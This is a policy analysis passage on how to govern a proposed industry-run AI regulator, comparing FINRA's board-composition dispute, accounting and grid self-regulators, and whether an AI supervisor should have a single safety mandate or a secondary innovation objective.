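British and EU law still protect financial supervisors in ways that American law no longer can. The head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is a deputy governor of the Bank of England, whom the Bank can remove only on listed grounds, such as unfitness or long absence, and only with the finance minister's consent. Parliament could repeal these rules by ordinary statute. The European Central Bank has stronger protection because the EU treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments, and every member state must agree to change the treaties. Governments also cannot freely dismiss the national central bank governors who sit on its main decision-making body. In 2019 the EU's highest court overturned Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, who faced a corruption investigation, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. The treaties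 also shield the European Commission from instructions by national governments, but they do not protect the EU AI Office from the Commission.

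## Would an industry-run body under a government agency be independent?

Mark Thomas wants a private board for AI mainly because a president could not dismiss its members. But the board would also need to be independent of the developers, who would elect some of its members and have to obey its rules. FINRA, the model for his proposal, has kept industry representatives in the minority on its board since the 1990s. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let them hold the majority.

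### FINRA's money and its board

Brokers must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so a firm can escape FINRA's fees and rules only by giving up brokerage. Some firms do, for example by becoming investment advisers, which the SEC or a state oversees instead. The fees depend mainly on a firm's gross income, number of staff and trading volume, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra anticipates decline in operating revenue this year* (2022).

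FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of $1,623 million for 2026, after rebates to members. It can spend this money without a vote in Congress. The budget includes $140 million for new and unfinished projects, according to FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies*. Fines bring in much less. They totaled $74.2 million in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and FINRA may spend them only on approved purposes such as rebuilding a depleted reserve.

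Fee income rises and falls with the stock market. FINRA (2024) told its members that spending would outgrow revenue and that its board had unanimously approved higher fees. Trading then boomed. Barnes reports in *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* that FINRA returned $100 million of the $1.4 billion it collected in 2025, after returning $50 million for 2024.

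FINRA (2026) explains in a letter about the rebate that its board approves the budget, the fees and any money returned to members, although it must also submit fee increases to the SEC. Board members who are executives of fee-paying firms therefore help decide how much FINRA spends on overseeing those firms. Banks have no vote on the budget of the PRA or the OCC.

Industry governors hold ten seats on FINRA's board, FINRA's chief executive holds one and public governors hold the rest, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Small firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three. The board itself appoints the public governors, currently twelve, from a nominating committee's candidates, according to Mondo Visione's *FINRA Announces Appointment of Four New Board Governors* (2026). FINRA (2026) announced in July that the board had reelected its chair,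 Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial.

The SEC oversees FINRA and can delete, add to or rewrite any of its rules, though Thomas notes that it rarely edits them. FINRA's by-laws count as rules, so FINRA cannot change the makeup of its board without the SEC's approval.

### The Nasdaq case of 1996

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated brokers and owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of those brokers made their living. In 1990, NASD members in regional districts elected 21 of its 31 governors. The board chose nine more from the industry, listed companies and the public, and the president held the last seat.

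Four years later the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers, who could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used the odd eighths in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. Although the dealers were competitors, they all gained from avoiding odd eighths.

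On 8 August 1996 the SEC settled a case against the NASD over its failure to police the market. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the commission found that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over the NASD's regulatory work. The NASD had put far more effort into pursuing small trading firms whose quick orders cost the dealers money than into investigating the dealers.

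The settlement contained 14 undertakings. One required the NASD to fill at least half the seats on its board and several committees with people from outside the industry, and another protected the NASD's internal auditors.

The NASD had already begun to change its board by the time of the settlement. Four months earlier, the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) had let a new structure take effect. A reorganization described in NASD's *Notice to Members 97-75* then kept the staff who regulated brokers separate from the staff who ran Nasdaq. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The by-laws that SEC (2007) approved for the merged body required public governors to outnumber industry governors.

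The public majority on FINRA's board depends on a settlement and a set of by-laws, and the SEC can agree to change both. Congress did not require that majority. The statute behind FINRA requires fair representation of members and at least one director from outside the industry.

### FINRA's request to change its board

FINRA filed its proposal on 2 November 2026. Its by-laws now allow a board of 16 to 25 members. Bureaucracy Times reports that the new board would have 13 to 20, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, and the largest would have ten, nine and the chief executive. The chief executive could force a tie by siding with the public governors if the gap were one seat, but if it were two, the industry governors would win any vote on which they agreed.

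Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. Industry governors could hold the majority on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair.

The nominating committee may matter more than how the board's seats are divided between industry and the public. An industry majority could choose the candidates for the public seats and then vote them in. A public governor who wanted another term would then need the approval of the industry members she was supposed to restrain.

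FINRA argues that the original reason for the rule disappeared when the NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that professional staff decide on enforcement, that members take no part in judging cases, and that the SEC still oversees everything. It also expects a smaller board with more industry knowledge to work better. The point about Nasdaq is fair, since giving it up removed the worst conflict of interest. But a broker with no stake in an exchange can still want lighter rules on commissions or a smaller budget for its inspectors.

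The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* docket shows that the commission issued notice of the filing on 10 November, set a 4 December deadline for comments and had listed no decision by late November. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve a change, reject it or open a longer review, which can last up to 240 days in all. FINRA has applied separately for release from the 1996 undertaking on its board and committees, so the SEC must agree to both requests.

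Congress could prevent a similar request from an AI body by requiring an independent majority by statute. Developers would then have to persuade both chambers to change the requirement, not just an agency whose leaders the president can replace.

### How FINRA treats its large members

There is little good evidence on whether FINRA is more lenient with its biggest members. The closest study, published in 2012 by law professor Stavros Gadinis, compared the SEC's cases against brokerages of different sizes. The SEC was more likely to charge only the company, and no individuals, when it acted against a big firm. It was also less likely to bar a big firm's employees from the industry for similar violations. Large firms apparently get gentler treatment even from a government agency, so making the examiners government employees would not remove the problem.

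FINRA also runs the arbitration system through which customers bring claims against brokers. Both sides strike names from a random list of arbitrators. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that arbitrators with a record of favoring the industry were 40% more likely to be selected for a case. Firms that arbitrate frequently tend to know these records, while most customers are going through arbitration for the first time.

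FINRA sometimes punishes large members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. This was FINRA's largest penalty up to then, but it was less than 4% of Robinhood's revenue that year.

More recently, FINRA has become friendlier to firms. Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026), a blog post from a compliance software company, says that new disciplinary actions fell 14.4% in 2025 and attributes this to deregulation, though one year's fall could also mean fewer violations. FINRA has begun letting some firms that report their own failures investigate and fix them internally, according to Global Relay's *FINRA modernizes oversight from structural reforms to smarter enforcement*. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA also commissioned an outside review of its enforcement, whose recommendations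 could make it easier for firms to earn credit for cooperating. These reforms may be sensible for paperwork errors, but an AI developer that could investigate its own failed safety test would control the evidence that an examiner most needs.

### Thomas's board for AI, step by step

Thomas wants members of the AI body to elect the industry governors, because a seat for every company would make the board too large and guarantee each company a vote. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. He does not specify the board's size, but it could have, for example, four industry governors and six independents.

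The first independent board members need a special procedure because no board exists yet to choose them. Congress could name them in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics.

After that, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate whenever an independent seat fell vacant. The candidate would need a majority of each group, meaning at least three of the four industry governors and three of the five remaining independents. The agency could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Governors would serve staggered terms.

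Technical staff, rather than the board, would draft the rules with help from engineers on loan from the developers, and separate enforcement staff would examine the companies. The board would vote on the drafts and hear appeals. Each developer would appoint a safety officer, and these officers would form a committee that could report new dangers directly to the board. Their reports would give the independent governors a source of information besides their industry colleagues, though the officers would still work for the developers.

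| | FINRA now | FINRA's proposal | Thomas's AI board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 12 public, 10 industry | Industry ahead by one or two | Independents ahead by two or three |
| Who picks public or independent governors | The board, from a committee's list | The same, but industry could control the committee | Both groups must approve |
| Time in office | Up to six years in a row | Up to nine years in a row | Terms of more than four years |
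| What protects the balance | By-laws and a 1996 settlement | By-laws | The statute, if Congress writes it in |

Thomas also expects the body to be tempted to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. To prevent this, he would give the AI agency two powers that other federal agencies already have. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the private body that sets standards for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular problem, but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself. With both powers, the AI agency could, for instance, give the body six months to propose tests for models that developers use only internally, and write the tests itself if the proposal was inadequate.

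The agency could also enforce rules directly against a developer and punish the industry-run body for failing to enforce them. Thomas thinks the industry would rather do both jobs than leave them to the government.

The threat works only if the agency can carry it out. Writing tests for unreleased models takes scarce engineers, and their pay was one of Thomas's main reasons for having a private body. Without them, the agency would struggle to write a good rule, though it could still reject a bad one. The agency must also be willing to act, which depends on the president after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

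### The objections

In a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele argues from the history of financial crises that industry bodies cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record gives his argument some support. In 2009 a committee of its board reported that at least five sources had given the NASD credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member firm. Staff dropped the matter partly because they thought the certificates were outside their authority. Stanford's fraud grew to about $7 billion.

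But SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, and the commission did not sue him until 2009. Thomas can also answer that his plan keeps public oversight, since his agency could overrule the board at every stage. Steele's argument is stronger against plans that describe the private body in detail and leave the agency above it vague, as Google's and Hassabis's do. The SEC and the Justice Department had to step in to end the pricing habit on Nasdaq, and a weak agency could not have done it.

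The Cato Institute worries instead that the government would gradually take over an industry-run body. When Congress began regulating stock exchanges in 1934, it left them to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation then fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the exchanges' rules and punishments and to impose its own. The SEC also pressured the exchanges informally. A private AI regulator that could block a release would face the same pressure.

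The commentary concedes that some of this takeover was justified, which weakens the objection. If the government stepped in because private regulators were failing, that favors starting with a stronger agency. FINRA has also kept advantages that Thomas wants, including its own pay scales and funding that Congress does not vote on. Its request for a new board would move power back toward the industry.

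Cato's alternative is to have several specialist bodies. The federal cybersecurity agency would oversee the one for cybersecurity, the health department would oversee the one for biology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set a minimum standard for all of them. If each danger had one compulsory body, a developer could not avoid a strict cybersecurity examiner by choosing a different body. But one model can pose several dangers, and five or six small boards would need even more independent experts than one large board.

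Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's makeup can ever secure its independence. They describe "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result. Counting the public seats would not reveal this. FINRA's definition of independence excludes anyone with a material business relationship with a member firm, which is workable because many retired judges and finance professors have never worked for a broker. But in AI, a large share of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, own shares in one, or depend on one for research money or computing power.

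A stricter definition could exclude people with any of these ties in the previous three years and require governors to publish their holdings annually. This would shrink the pool of eligible experts, but Thomas argues convincingly that governors need judgment and political skill more than technical brilliance. He compares the ideal governor to an activist investor, whereas Hassabis had imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A former bank examiner who can recognize an evasive answer might do the job better than a famous researcher who owns shares in a developer.

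David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, fears that the big developers want regulation because it would hurt their rivals. Axios reported in December that he had called Dario Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture". Amodei proposed giving powers to the government, but the charge is stronger against an industry body in which developers have votes. Suppose the rules require $20 million of testing for each new model. Testing one model would take 0.025% of revenue for a developer with $80 billion, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million.

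Thomas tries to prevent this by having the agency decide who must join, and by including start-ups that develop new models. But a new company would normally join only after it had trained a very large model, and by then its competitors would have helped write the rules. It would depend on the independent governors to notice that a rule kept newcomers out without making anyone safer. It is also easy to allege capture whenever incumbents like a rule. Some expensive tests could be necessary, and a legislator can't identify them from Sacks's objection alone.

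### With five members instead of 3,000

FINRA's elections work because it has more than 3,000 members, too many for any one broker to dominate. If five AI developers elect four governors and each has one vote for every seat, any three can win all four seats by voting together. If each has only a single vote, four companies can elect their own executives and leave the fifth out. Thomas accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat at first, with elections starting once membership passes a set number, but an industry with five leading companies might never reach that number.

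His rule for choosing independents is also riskier with so few members. A candidate needs the support of three of the four industry governors, so any two can block her. Those two might represent companies with a financial tie, such as Google and Anthropic, in which Google has invested. If the industry governors blocked every candidate, two vacancies would leave the board tied four to four, and a third would give the industry a majority. With six independents on staggered five-year terms, the third vacancy would come after about two and a half years.

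FINRA governors stay in office until a successor qualifies, and an AI statute could copy this. But the industry could then keep a lenient governor in place by rejecting every replacement. It might be better to fill any seat left vacant for 90 days by drawing lots among the nominating committee's candidates, so that companies would gain nothing by blocking a candidate.

An industry-run AI body would also be unable to threaten expulsion credibly. FINRA can expel one small brokerage without disrupting the market, but expelling one of five AI developers would take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Thomas would have the private body impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and suspensions to the agency.

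Accounting offers a closer precedent than brokerage, because before 2002 five firms audited nearly all large American companies. Every three years, each hired another accounting firm to review its quality controls. In about 25 years, no major firm had given another an unfavorable report. Deloitte's favorable review of Arthur Andersen appeared in January 2002, a month after Enron, whose books Andersen had audited, went bankrupt. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals scrutinized. These auditors were also rivals, but each knew that the others might one day review its own work.

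A board of respected outsiders was supposed to oversee the system, but the profession funded the board. In 2000, at the SEC's request, the board began to investigate whether the firms had broken the rules on independence from clients. The profession's association refused to pay for the investigation.

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest auditors every year. No more than two of its five members may be accountants. Most of its money comes from the companies being audited, so an auditor cannot threaten its budget by withholding a fee. But the SEC appoints its members, and new SEC leaders replaced the whole board in 2017 and forced out its chair in 2021 and 2025. Thomas's method of appointment would avoid that but would give the industry a veto.

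The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the private body that sets electricity grid standards, has a board made up entirely of trustees who are independent of the power companies. The industry helps elect them and votes on draft standards. This arrangement would suit Thomas's division of labor, in which staff and engineers on loan draft the rules and the board only approves them. Industry governors would then bring little technical knowledge that the board couldn't get from its committees. They might make developers more willing to accept the board's decisions, but with compulsory membership developers would have to accept them anyway.

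## Should the supervisor have one goal, safety, or also promote innovation?

Even a board with no ties to industry would be lenient with developers if the law required it to help them grow. Some AI proposals come close to such a requirement. Google wants to balance safety against innovation and speed to market, and the *FRONTIER Act* would have officials weigh a model's dangers against its benefits.

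A legislature can choose among four arrangements. It can give the supervisor a single goal, safety. It can set safety and innovation as equal goals and let officials decide how to trade one off against the other. It can make safety the primary goal and innovation a secondary objective, which officials must pursue only so far as safety allows. Or it can require officials to consider innovation before they make a decision, but not to promote it. British statutes call this having "regard" to innovation.

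Examiners might want six weeks to test a new model when the developer offers extra computers that would finish the same tests in four. A supervisor with a secondary innovation objective would have to accept the offer, because the quicker test is just as safe. A supervisor whose only goal is safety would have no legal reason to save the two weeks. If the quicker test missed a few dangers, the secondary objective would not justify it, but a supervisor that gives safety and innovation equal weight could still choose it. A supervisor that only had to consider innovation could insist on six weeks in either case, provided it had thought about the alternative.

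How much a secondary objective matters depends on how the law defines the primary goal. If officials must make AI as safe as possible, they can favor innovation only when two options are equally safe, which hardly ever happens. If they must keep risk below a set level, innovation can guide every choice that meets the standard:

best option = the one with the largest benefit, among those with risk ≤ the legal limit

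### Why officials favor work that others can count

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a theory of what happens when a worker has several jobs and her employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on encouraging curiosity. In the simplest version, the worker has a fixed number of hours and doesn't mind how she divides them between two jobs. Her reward is

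reward = a × (measured output of job 1) + b × (measured output of job 2)

If nobody can measure one of an employee's two jobs, her employer can't tie pay to it, and any bonus for the other job, however small, will lead her to spend all her hours on that one. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable jobs to different people.

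An AI supervisor told to promote both safety and innovation would be under pressure to move staff away from safety, where results are harder to see. Suppose it has 100 examiners, of whom 50 test models for dangers and 50 process applications to launch products. Each examiner who processes applications gets two extra products a year to market, worth $5 million each to the public. Each examiner who tests models reduces expected losses from catastrophes by $30 million a year, but no one can observe this reduction. Under pressure to show results, the agency's head moves 20 examiners from testing to applications. The public gains products worth $200 million a year, but expected losses from catastrophes rise by $600 million a year.

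| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra launches a year | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Public benefit from launches | $500 million | $700 million | +$200 million |
| Expected losses averted | $1,500 million | $900 million | −$600 million |

The public is $400 million worse off, but the agency can report 40% more launches. If a catastrophe would cost $60 billion, the extra $600 million in expected losses means the yearly chance of one has risen by one percentage point, perhaps from 2% to 3%. Most likely no catastrophe would happen for years, and the agency's head would look like a good manager.

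American drug regulation provides some evidence of this effect. Since the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. Officials at the agency disputed some of the data.

Government examiners rarely get bonuses, but they care about their reputations. Outsiders can judge an agency's officials by results more easily when it has one clear mission, because with several, a poor result might reflect either a lack of ability or a decision to concentrate on another mission. In a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, officials therefore make less effort overall as the number of missions grows. Vague missions weaken their motivation further, because nobody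 knows which results to judge them by.

These theories about effort assume that the jobs compete for time. They apply less well when doing one job helps with the other, as sometimes happens at central banks.

### Britain's competitiveness duty

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) oversaw the soundness of most British financial firms and how they treated customers. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* required it to take into account, among other things, the desirability of facilitating innovation and keeping the country competitive. The law ranked these considerations below the agency's objectives, such as protecting consumers and maintaining confidence in the financial system.

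In October 2008 the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), paying £45.5 billion for a stake that was worth about £20 billion three years later. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes how lightly the agency had supervised its biggest banks. In June 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators devoted to similar banks. From 2006, a bank that seemed well managed and cooperative could receive a "regulatory dividend", such as a lower capital requirement or less frequent risk assessments. RBS received this dividend in 2006 and 2007. According to City AM's *RBS REPORT*, the FSA had six people supervising the bank in August 2007, compared with 23 after the crisis.

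Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman weeks before the rescue, published *The Turner Review* in March 2009. He attributed the agency's old approach to a belief that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers understand its risks better than regulators do. Supervisors had therefore checked whether banks had proper procedures and seldom challenged their business models. His account of that approach does not mention the competitiveness duty.

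Three months later, Turner did blame competitiveness. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Confessions of the London regulator* (2009) quotes a Financial Times report in which he said that regulators in many countries had focused too much on making their home markets attractive. He said the FSA would put less emphasis on London's competitiveness.

In July 2010, a new UK government went further in its consultation on replacing the FSA, writing that there was "a strong argument" that excessive concern for competitiveness had helped cause the regulatory failure. It proposed a bank supervisor with one primary objective that would prevail over any other consideration. In 2013, Parliament replaced the FSA with the PRA, which oversees firms' soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers. The old competitiveness duty no longer has effect.

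### Did the duty cause the failure?

The ministers' argument was plausible, but they gave no example of a decision that the duty had changed. The FSA's report on RBS has better evidence of political pressure, including McCarthy's letter. In a passage quoted by City AM, the FSA wrote that tougher supervision before the crisis would have brought "extensive complaints" about harm to London's competitiveness. The FSA was probably right, although it had an interest in sharing the blame. But politicians could have applied the same pressure even if the statute had never mentioned competitiveness.

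Comparisons with other countries don't settle the matter either. Turner notes that more than 30 OCC examiners could be on site at a bank the size of Citibank, yet intensive American supervision was no better at preventing failures. He found no clear relationship between a country's success in the crisis and either its supervisory style or the structure of its agencies. Canada and Spain had suffered less with quite different systems. (The comparison was premature, since Spain's savings banks needed a European rescue in 2012.)

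Australia is harder for critics of mixed mandates to explain. Australian law requires the bank supervisor to balance safety against efficiency and competition while promoting financial stability (Kirakul, Yong and Zamil, 2021, *The universe of supervisory mandates*). None of Australia's large banks failed in 2008. A mining boom helped them, so their survival doesn't prove that the mandate was harmless, but it makes it hard to argue that any mention of competition in a mandate makes a supervisor ineffective.

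The RBS report gives stronger support to a different explanation. The same FSA teams checked whether banks were sound and whether they treated customers fairly. The agency concluded that this combination risked drawing attention away from soundness when the economy was calm, and its managers had come to treat soundness as the lower priority. Turner also thought banking supervision had come to focus too much on customer protection. Unfair treatment is easier to notice because customers can complain, whereas a bank that is slowly running short of cash may look healthy until the week it fails. This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would predict, and it happened between two protective goals, which suggests that a supervisor can neglect its most important job even without a duty to promote anything.

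### The return of competitiveness as a secondary objective

Britain's supervisors soon had more than one goal. In 2014 the PRA gained a secondary objective of facilitating effective competition. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both the PRA and the FCA a further secondary objective of facilitating the British economy's international competitiveness and its growth in the medium to long term. They must pursue it, but only as far as their main objectives and international standards allow.

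The new objective has affected decisions. In January 2025 the PRA postponed stricter international capital rules by a year, to January 2027, partly because nobody knew when the United States would adopt them, and it also cited competitiveness and growth. The PRA judged that waiting would not make banks unsafe, but outsiders have no good way to check this, since a year's delay might do no visible damage even if it was a mistake.

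Many in Parliament thought the regulators had changed too little. In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published *Growing pains* (2025), the report of its inquiry into the objective. Financial Institutions News' *FCA responds to Lords Committee report on competitiveness and growth objective* reports that the committee concluded that a culture of risk aversion, uncertainty and inefficiency were holding the objective back. The FCA replied that Britain routinely ranked highly for favorable regulation but that there was no room for complacency. It was already cutting the time it took to authorize firms and planned a "concierge service" by October.

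The government's Leeds reforms, announced in July 2025, included a proposal to cut the legal deadline for deciding a new firm's complete application from six months to four. The Lords committee welcomed the government's first steps but formally challenged its reply to the inquiry, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025). Peers debating the issue on 11 March 2026 saw encouraging signs but were not yet sure that the regulators' culture was changing (Hansard, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)*, 2026).

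Several of these changes concern speed, which is easier to measure than the failures a supervisor prevents. Faster decisions can be an improvement, because leaving a form unread for two months makes nobody safer. But a target becomes risky when examiners have to shorten the review itself, not just the wait, to meet it. Nobody has yet shown that the objective has increased growth or made banks less safe, and three years is too short to tell.

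### Regulators that promoted their own industries

The American savings-and-loan regulator had a more direct duty to promote its industry. Congress created the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1932 and the following year gave it the job of encouraging and developing thrifts. The Bank Board also supervised thrifts and controlled the fund that insured their deposits.

When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent. The Bank Board responded by cutting their minimum capital from 5% to 3% and loosening its accounting rules, so some insolvent thrifts appeared sound. Many used the extra time to make risky investments. More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

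The Bank Board's purpose of helping thrifts grow probably made it slow to close them, but it had other reasons to wait. The insurance fund had too little money to pay the depositors of every insolvent thrift, and Congress had allowed thrifts to take more risks. Politicians also intervened directly on behalf of thrifts such as Lincoln Savings. Congress abolished the Bank Board in 1989, but its successor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was later just as slow to act against Washington Mutual.

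Other American agencies lost promotional duties after a disaster or years of criticism. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided its work in 1974. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated drilling safety until the Interior Department broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. These reforms removed obvious conflicts, but there is little evidence on whether they improved safety. The FAA had already lost its duty to promote aviation when it let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Critics of the nuclear regulator complained instead that it blocked useful reactors,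 and in 2024 Congress ordered it to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

### When a second job helps the first

Some central banks also have two jobs, supervising banks and setting interest rates. In 1999 Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell examined whether supervising banks helped the Federal Reserve set interest rates. They found that its confidential bank ratings could have improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment by both its own staff and private forecasters. The officials who set interest rates also seemed to use this information.

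The two jobs can also conflict. Vasso Ioannidou found in 2005 that the Fed became more lenient with banks when it raised interest rates, while the OCC and the FDIC, which do not set rates, showed no such change. The Fed may have wanted to relieve some of the pressure that higher rates put on banks. Neither study measured whether combining the jobs affected the number of bank failures. Fraccaroli's comparison of countries suggests that combining them makes little difference to bad loans.

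Bank supervisors usually have several goals. Kirakul and colleagues surveyed authorities in 27 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They found that 17 of them had at least ten objectives besides the safety of banks. At least 20 had four or more that involved promotion or development, such as attracting foreign firms or encouraging financial technology. Only nine ranked their objectives, seven of them by law. About half acknowledged that their goals could conflict.

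Singapore's supervisor must develop the country as a financial center, but financial stability and a sound reputation come first. The international Basel standards also require supervisors to put the safety of banks above any other task. The survey shows how common mixed mandates are, but it did not test whether supervisors with ranked goals do better.

Kirakul and colleagues also describe how promoting innovation can distort a licensing decision even if no one orders leniency. A unit that encourages new technology may spend months helping a company prepare its application, which makes it harder for the licensing unit in the same agency to refuse. An AI supervisor could face the same pressure if it advised a start-up on its product and later decided whether the product was safe to release.

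### The case for a second goal

An official who approves a dangerous model may have to explain her decision to Congress. But if she delays a useful one, a patient may get his treatment a year late because researchers had to wait for the model, and he will probably never know why. If safety is her only goal, she has a strong reason to order another test, and no one at the agency has the job of asking what harm the delay will do.

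A supervisor told only to reduce risk can impose large costs on users. Suppose a model would be worth $150 million a month to its users and has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million. The supervisor would order another month of testing that halved this risk, even though the delay would cost users $150 million and reduce expected damage by only $5 million.

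Drug regulation has drawn this complaint too. After Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked, the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law was mainly responsible and that patients had lost more by missing out on new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Other economists attributed more of the decline to a shortage of new discoveries. Officials at the time had little reason to find out which explanation was right.

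Delay can also help foreign rivals, whose models an American supervisor may be unable to control. Thomas would require foreign models to meet American rules but admits that determined users could get around a block and that the rules would work better on companies than on individuals. If a six-month delay led millions of people to switch to an untested foreign model, the delay might make them less safe. American developers would also lose income, engineers and influence over international standards. Wills favors supervision but warns that overly vigorous supervisors could impede useful innovation.

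These are good reasons to consider the harm delay can cause, but some of them don't require an innovation goal. A supervisor whose only goal was public safety could properly take into account whether users would turn to a more dangerous model. It could also allow a model's quick release because hospitals needed it to find flaws in their software before attackers did. The law would only have to define safety in terms of the total danger to the public, including the danger from delay.

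That definition still leaves out benefits that have nothing to do with safety, such as cheaper translation or better tax software. The calculation about testing also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of a $100 billion disaster were one in 100, the extra month would save $500 million. The month is worth its cost whenever the chance exceeds 0.3%. Developers can estimate lost sales fairly well, but no one can estimate a danger that has never occurred with similar accuracy. An agency that compared the two would tend to trust the sales estimate more, even if the danger were the larger loss.

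Supporters of a single goal can add that innovation already has powerful advocates, since developers have lawyers and lobbyists, and presidents like economic growth. Dewatripont and Tirole showed in another 1999 paper why it can help to give opposing causes to different people. Someone who must gather evidence for both sides gains little when her findings cancel out, so she may not look very hard. Two advocates who each argue one side have a stronger reason to search. Another government office could therefore publish its own estimate of the losses from each delay, and the supervisor would have to respond.

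### Four mandates for an AI supervisor

The table applies the four arrangements to two decisions. In the middle column, a model has met the legal safety standard, but another month of tests would make it slightly safer. In the right column, a model has failed a required test of whether it helps with biological weapons, and a foreign company is about to launch a similar product.

| Arrangement | Passed, but could be safer | Failed, with a rival about to launch | Main weakness |
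|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | Keep testing | Hold the model | No cost for needless delay |
| Two equal goals | Officials may choose either | Officials may release it | Almost any decision is defensible |
| Safety first, innovation second | Release the model | Hold it, and choose the quickest safe repair | Depends on a good safety standard |
| Safety, with a duty to consider innovation | Officials decide after considering the delay | Hold it after considering the rival | Can become paperwork or a channel for pressure |

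Making safety and innovation equal goals seems the worst choice, because it gives officials the most freedom and leaves the public least able to judge how officials used it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of adequate safety has a similar problem. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $400 billion disaster. The expected damage is $40 billion, so the model would count as adequately safe under a simple comparison. A legal limit on the chance of catastrophe, if set below 10%, would rule the model out regardless of its benefits.

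Ranking safety first and innovation second would avoid this result, provided that the law also set such a ceiling. Since nobody can yet measure the risk precisely, the supervisor would have to express the ceiling through tests, and it could not approve a model that failed one, whatever the model's benefits. The innovation objective could then cover only how the supervisor works. The supervisor might have to decide by a deadline, use a developer's earlier results when they were reliable, and choose the cheaper of two equally good safeguards. If it missed the deadline, the model would stay unreleased, and the agency's head might have to explain the delay publicly.

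A safety-only mandate would work in much the same way as one with a secondary objective to promote innovation, if both carried the same procedural duties. The evidence from finance is too weak to show which would produce better decisions. A secondary objective gives politicians another way to press for leniency, as Britain's regulators have found, but a supervisor that never had to consider the drawbacks of delay might lose political support and then its powers.

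### A safety supervisor inside the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act and Thomas's July plan would put the government's AI supervisor in the Commerce Department, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already is. Federal law requires the department to foster and promote American commerce, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a program to help American companies sell AI systems abroad. A Commerce secretary trying to close such a sale would have a reason to dislike a public warning about the developer's model.

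Thomas acknowledges that the Commerce Department leans toward industry. He would still use it because of the center's expertise, and he expects any supervisor's attitude to follow the party in power, whichever department houses it. The export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly support his view, since a department that always favored industry would be unlikely to impose them. But Commerce had not become a consistent safety regulator either, because it could restrict a developer one month and promote its products the next, depending on what the White House wanted.

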